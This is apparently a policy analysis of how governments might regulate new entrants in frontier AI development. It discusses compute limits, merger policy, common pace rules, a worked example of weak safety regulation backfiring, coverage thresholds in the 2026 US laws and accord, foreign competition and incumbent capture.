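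Compute limits restrict how much computing power a company can use to train a model. They are easier to check than safeguards because large data centres are hard to hide. In the example from Jensen and colleagues, halving all computing power multiplies safety by 1.19 if the trade-off is strong and by 0.84 if it is weak. A fixed limit becomes less strict as methods improve. If Flapping Airplanes finds a way to train powerful models with little computing power, companies could build dangerous systems without reaching the limit.

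**Merger policy** affects entry indirectly, because many founders and investors hope to sell their company to a larger one, and blocking such sales would discourage some of them from starting. Letting two frontier developers merge removes a competitor from the race but does not oblige the merged company to use its lead for safety. Jensen and colleagues mention a related idea by Stafford and Trager, in which a leader shares some technology with a laggard that agrees to leave the race. The leader has a reason to offer this if the two are not too close in capability. Between companies, such a deal would closely resemble paying a competitor to close.

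Xu and colleagues find that when a developer buys a company that builds on its model, users benefit if the model becomes much easier to adapt with experience. If experience matters little, the purchase can harm users, because the merged company no longer chooses among rival models. If a developer buys a company that tests models, other developers lose an independent tester. Competition authorities should consider this loss even when the purchase does not affect prices.

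**A common rule on pace** slows all laboratories without excluding any. Gan considers a rule that delays every laboratory by at most 12 months. In his main scenario, three laboratories race and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. The best such rule lowers that chance to 47 per cent, while removing one laboratory and letting the other two race lowers it only to 53 per cent. Both figures depend on the starting risk of 75 per cent, which Gan took from the AI Futures Project.

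A common rule on pace also weakens the case for limiting entry. If every laboratory has to keep the same pace, a new one can't make its rivals hurry, and the main remaining concern is the danger of its own systems. Such a rule is hard to enforce because a company that secretly speeds up gains an advantage. Companies that agree on a pace among themselves also risk lawsuits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A rule made by law would avoid much of this legal risk.

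### How a weak safety rule can backfire

Many new companies adapt models that other firms have built. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how setting a modest safety standard for these companies' finished products, but none for the underlying models, can make the products less safe.

Suppose a model developer and a specialist that adapts its model share their revenue equally. Each point of safety brings in $4 million because customers prefer safer products. Each company's cost, in millions of dollars, is the square of the number of points it adds. Without regulation, each adds one point, so the product scores 2. Revenue is $8 million, and each company earns $3 million after costs.

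A regulator now requires the specialist's product to score at least 1.8, which is below its current score of 2. The model developer responds by stopping its safety work, since the specialist will have to reach 1.8 alone. The product's score falls to 1.8. The developer's profit rises to $3.6 million, while the specialist earns only $0.36 million but still prefers that to closing.

In this example, any standard between 1.5 and 2 has the same effect. A standard below 1.5 changes nothing, and one slightly above 2 makes the product safer but leaves the specialist with almost no profit. The regulator does much better by setting standards for both companies. If the developer must add at least 1.1 points and the finished product must score 2.2, each company earns $3.19 million. Both gain because each would otherwise do too little safety work. Each pays the full cost of its own work but gets only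 half the revenue.

The example fixes the companies' revenue shares, whereas in the main model the companies bargain over them after the regulator announces the standards. Laufer and colleagues find that weak standards backfire in a wide range of cases, provided that without regulation the model developer would have done some safety work and the specialist would have made a profit. In one of their examples with three specialists, a standard for the specialists alone makes two of the three products less safe.

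In these examples, customers pay for safety and the specialist has only one supplier. If the specialist could switch to another model, the developer would have more reason to keep its own model safe. The examples also don't cover catastrophes that customers ignore. They still give a good reason not to put all the duties on small companies that build on someone else's model.

### Which developers the 2026 rules cover

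The main frontier laws and bills do roughly the opposite. They regulate companies that train the largest models and exempt most small developers.

| Rule | Who it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| Utah's HB 286 | The same training threshold, with the heaviest duties from $500 million in annual revenue | Failed in 2026 |
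| Federal FRONTIER Act | Developers that train models above 10^26 operations | Still a bill |

An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, it needs about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 of them. At $2 an hour, this costs about $140 million. A company like Mint Security, with $35 million, could not afford to cross the 10^26 threshold, but Discovery Loop could.

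Revenue is a worse guide to danger than spending on computing power. SSI had billions of dollars but no product by mid-2026, so it would escape the main duties of a law that imposes them only on companies with $500 million in revenue. A spending threshold would exempt small companies without exempting rich ones that have nothing to sell, but it would still miss a company that adapts a dangerous open model at little cost.

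The details of the American rules could soon change. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House opposed the Utah bill, but its author plans to bring it back. The FRONTIER Act would originally have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the act's sponsors proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand.

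The White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't bind companies that did not sign it. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September and promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is not legally enforceable even against these six, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

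The text refers to the responsibilities of "every company", and Crowell & Moring point out that it purports to represent companies that use frontier models as well as those that train them. That wording has no legal force. On 3 December the government met representatives of the same six signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI. They agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

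A newcomer can avoid the cost of an audit by not signing the US AI accord, though some customers may ask for an audit anyway. The accord sets no common test, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so developers that sign can choose different auditors and methods.

The accord also leaves every company free to set its own pace. Gan uses his main scenario to estimate the effect of increasing safety research without limiting speed. If all three laboratories raised safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of their computing power, they would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. With the same increase in safety research and a common rule on pace, it would fall to 4 per cent.

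Even so, audit requirements give new safety suppliers paying customers at little cost to taxpayers. The signatories need outside auditors, Illinois has passed a law requiring safety audits, and California is creating a process to approve AI auditors. These measures will improve safety only if auditors can report bad results without losing their next contract.

### Foreign developers

The usual objection to limiting entry is that foreign companies will do what domestic ones can't. Suppose a domestic laboratory would add 0.02 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If the government bans it, there is a 60 per cent chance that its researchers and investors will help a less careful foreign laboratory, which would add 0.03 points. The expected addition is then 0.018 points, so the ban prevents only $2 billion of expected harm and isn't worth doing if the country gives up more than that in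 benefits.

Governments can respond by restricting the inputs that foreign developers need. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both American parties want stricter limits on exports of AI chips. Such limits are hard to enforce. Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, for example, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Export limits may slow foreign entrants, but they also give foreign governments a reason to fund their own chips and laboratories.

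A government can also influence products sold in its own market. Arbel suggests a tax credit for customers who buy certified AI, perhaps 10 per cent of what they spend, wherever the developer is based. He compares the credit to American tax advantages for energy-efficient goods, which led foreign manufacturers to redesign appliances and cars. But the credit would do little about open models that are free to download, or about foreign laboratories that don't need American customers.

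The objection is weaker against rules that cost little to follow. A company is unlikely to move abroad to avoid a short test, especially if it would lose access to customers at home. The objection doesn't apply to subsidies for published safety research, because foreign developers who use the findings also make their systems safer.

### Protection of incumbents

A second objection is that existing companies will shape the rules to keep competitors out. Stan cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed and then drafted the accord. The six signatories will also meet regularly to set safety standards. If Congress later turns those standards into law, newcomers will have to follow rules that their competitors wrote.

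Smaller laboratories have similar worries about the August framework. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended the briefing. The framework reportedly excludes open models, which could help newcomers by sparing them a review. But the exclusion could also hurt them if customers come to prefer closed models with government approval.

Small companies also have trouble following many different laws. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argues that inconsistent state rules cost smaller businesses the most and may drive some of them out of certain states. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to set a common standard that matches the strongest state protections, so that the public doesn't lose any.

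These complaints justify changing how the rules work, but not abandoning them. Governments can publish the tests, let newcomers help write the standards, pay part of small companies' testing costs, and check which developers each rule restricts. A common limit on pace slows the leaders most because they are moving fastest, while a licence that automatically approves existing developers restricts only their new competitors.

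Some proposals before Congress would restrict incumbents and entrants alike. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bills ranging from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence. Such a ban would stop OpenAI as well as SSI, so it would not protect incumbents from new competitors. It would have to pass the break-even test with far more at stake, because society would also lose whatever good a superintelligence might do.

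### Matching the policy to the entrant

The table assumes that ordinary law, including liability for accidents, applies to everyone. "No action" means no further measures for new companies.

| Entrant | Support if | No action if | Liability or testing duties if | Restrict if | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research group with nothing to sell | It would not open without help and will publish its findings | Charities already fund it | Its experiments could harm outsiders | It can't run dangerous experiments safely | What its staff would do otherwise, and whether developers use its findings |
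| Seller of safety tools or tests | It has no prototype yet, or the public gains far more than its customers | Investors or customers already pay for it | It tests dangerous abilities | It repeatedly fails to isolate its tests | Offers from investors, and independent checks of its test networks |
| Company that builds on another firm's model | Its product has large public benefits that it can't charge for | Its mistakes are small and customers notice them | It works in a field such as medicine, and the model's developer has duties too | A particular use is too dangerous to allow | Accident reports, and which company can prevent each fault most cheaply |
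| Developer of open models behind the frontier | It is working on safeguards that last after release | Its model adds little to what people can already download | Its model might help attackers | Tests find a serious danger that nobody could reverse after release | Tests before release, compared with existing open models |
| Capability-first laboratory | Its founders can't get funding, and its work has wide benefits and little risk | It trains only small models with limited abilities | It approaches the frontier or automates AI research | It fails the break-even test even with those duties | Offers from investors, distance from the leaders, and changes in rivals' testing |
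| Safety-first laboratory heading for the frontier | The money pays for published safety research, not for the race | It stays far from the frontier | It trains powerful models, whatever its purpose | It fails the same test as any other frontier laboratory | Safeguards that outsiders can check, and proof that it is far more careful than its rivals |
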